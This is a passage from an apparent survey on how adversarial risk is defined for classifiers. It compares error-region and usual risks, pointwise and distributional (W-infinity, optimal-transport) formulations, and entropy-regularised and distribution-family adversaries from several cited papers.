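The left side is Peng and Yang's distributional model, with a $W_\infty$ limit and the 0–1 loss. The usual risk and the error-region risk therefore differ in whether the label stays with the example or depends on its new position. Each risk has both a pointwise and a distributional form, so the difference is not between perturbing data and perturbing distributions.

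García Trillos and colleagues write that their results "unify all notions of adversarial robustness into the single DRO problem" (distributionally robust optimisation). This holds for the three models they study, with the exceptions for particular budgets. Their distributional problem does not include the error-region risk, because they assign infinite cost to any change of label. Pydi and Jog are more explicit about their scope, excluding the error-region and prediction-change risks in a remark.

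### Which label should count?

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region risk as the default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the moved input is misclassified. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it, and object that the usual risk can penalise a classifier that is right everywhere. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), once the budget lets the adversary move an input anywhere, a constant classifier minimises the usual risk, while the true labelling minimises the error-region risk. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts the error-region risk because its learning problems put considerable probability near the decision boundary.

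If labels are random, the counterpart of the error-region risk uses a new label drawn at the moved input. The Bayes classifier minimizes this risk at every budget, because it has the lowest expected loss at every point and therefore the lowest worst-case expected loss in every ball.

Error-region risk is hard to keep low because the learner has to match the true labels in places where there may be no data. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate this with strings whose first two bits are always equal. One possible labelling copies the first bit and another copies the second. The two agree on every sample but disagree once either bit is flipped. Whatever the learner does, its expected error-region risk is at least ½ for one of the two labellings. The usual risk needs only the label of the original example, so one can estimate it from labelled data, and it also makes sense when labels are random.

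### Other meanings of "distributional"

Some papers use "distributional" for an adversary who attaches a distribution to each input. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) look for a distribution of perturbations around each image, with no pixel changed by more than $\varepsilon$. This is a kernel adversary, as defined earlier, so it can do no more damage than one who picks the worst point. Dong and colleagues note that the best distribution would therefore collapse to a single point, and their method would become ordinary adversarial training.

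To prevent this, they reward the adversary for spreading out. If $L(\delta)$ is the loss after a perturbation $\delta$, the adversary chooses a density $p$ on the set $S$ of permitted perturbations to maximise the expected loss plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of $p$. If every density is available, the best one is proportional to $e^{L(\delta)/\lambda}$, and the maximum is

$$\lambda\ln\int_S e^{L(\delta)/\lambda}\,d\delta .$$

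For a continuous loss, this approaches the worst loss in $S$ as $\lambda$ falls to zero. In practice, Dong and colleagues use simpler families of densities, such as a normal distribution squeezed into the permitted range. On 100 test images, the average distance between the altered images was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for a standard attack started from random points. The method is meant to train against more varied attacks. The adversary never replaces the data distribution as a whole.

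Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give each input $x$ a family $\mathcal U(x)$ of distributions. The adversary chooses one of them, and chance then picks the altered input $z$. The loss of a classifier $h$ is

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{u\in\mathcal U(x)}\Pr_{z\sim u}\{h(z)\ne y\}\Bigr].$$

Some defences add random noise to an input before classifying it. Suppose an input is at 0, the adversary can shift it by at most 1, and the defence then adds noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the classifier errs above 1.5, the adversary's best shift is to 1. The noisy input is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the expected loss is ¼. An adversary who could choose the final point anywhere between −2 and 2 would cause a loss of 1.

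If the family contains a point mass at every point of the closed ball, the definition reduces to the usual adversarial risk. Ahmadi and colleagues mostly study small families. With at most $k$ distributions per input, the number of clean examples their learning guarantee requires grows only logarithmically in $k$.

### Which form do the authors prefer?

The catalogues that keep the label fixed differ in how they assess the pointwise and distributional forms. In 2019, Pydi and Jog called the pointwise formula adequate for most practical purposes, but used kernels instead in their proofs. Their 2022 paper compares the definitions without ranking them. García Trillos and colleagues prefer the distributional form because it is always well defined and, in their view, easier to work with, since optimal transport software can solve it. Peng and Yang consider output-aware attacks and distribution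 shifts reasonable assumptions for different applications.

The works also disagree about whether transport methods apply to $W_\infty$. Pydi and Jog argued in 2019 that classical duality theory does not apply, because $W_\infty$ depends on the longest move and is not the minimum of an average cost. The 0–∞ cost avoids this problem by expressing the same bound on how far points move in the form of a transport cost, and duality theory allows infinite costs if they are lower semicontinuous. García Trillos and colleagues could therefore use duality for the same adversary.

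Pydi and Jog's other reservation is about using a $W_\infty$ limit in distributionally robust optimisation. Researchers in that field usually centre the set of distributions on the observed sample and hope that it contains the true distribution. If the true distribution is unbounded, no finite $W_\infty$ budget is enough, because some of the distribution's mass is arbitrarily far from every observed example. This objection does not apply when $W_\infty$ is used to model an adversary, because the set is then centred on the true distribution and describes what an attacker can do to it.
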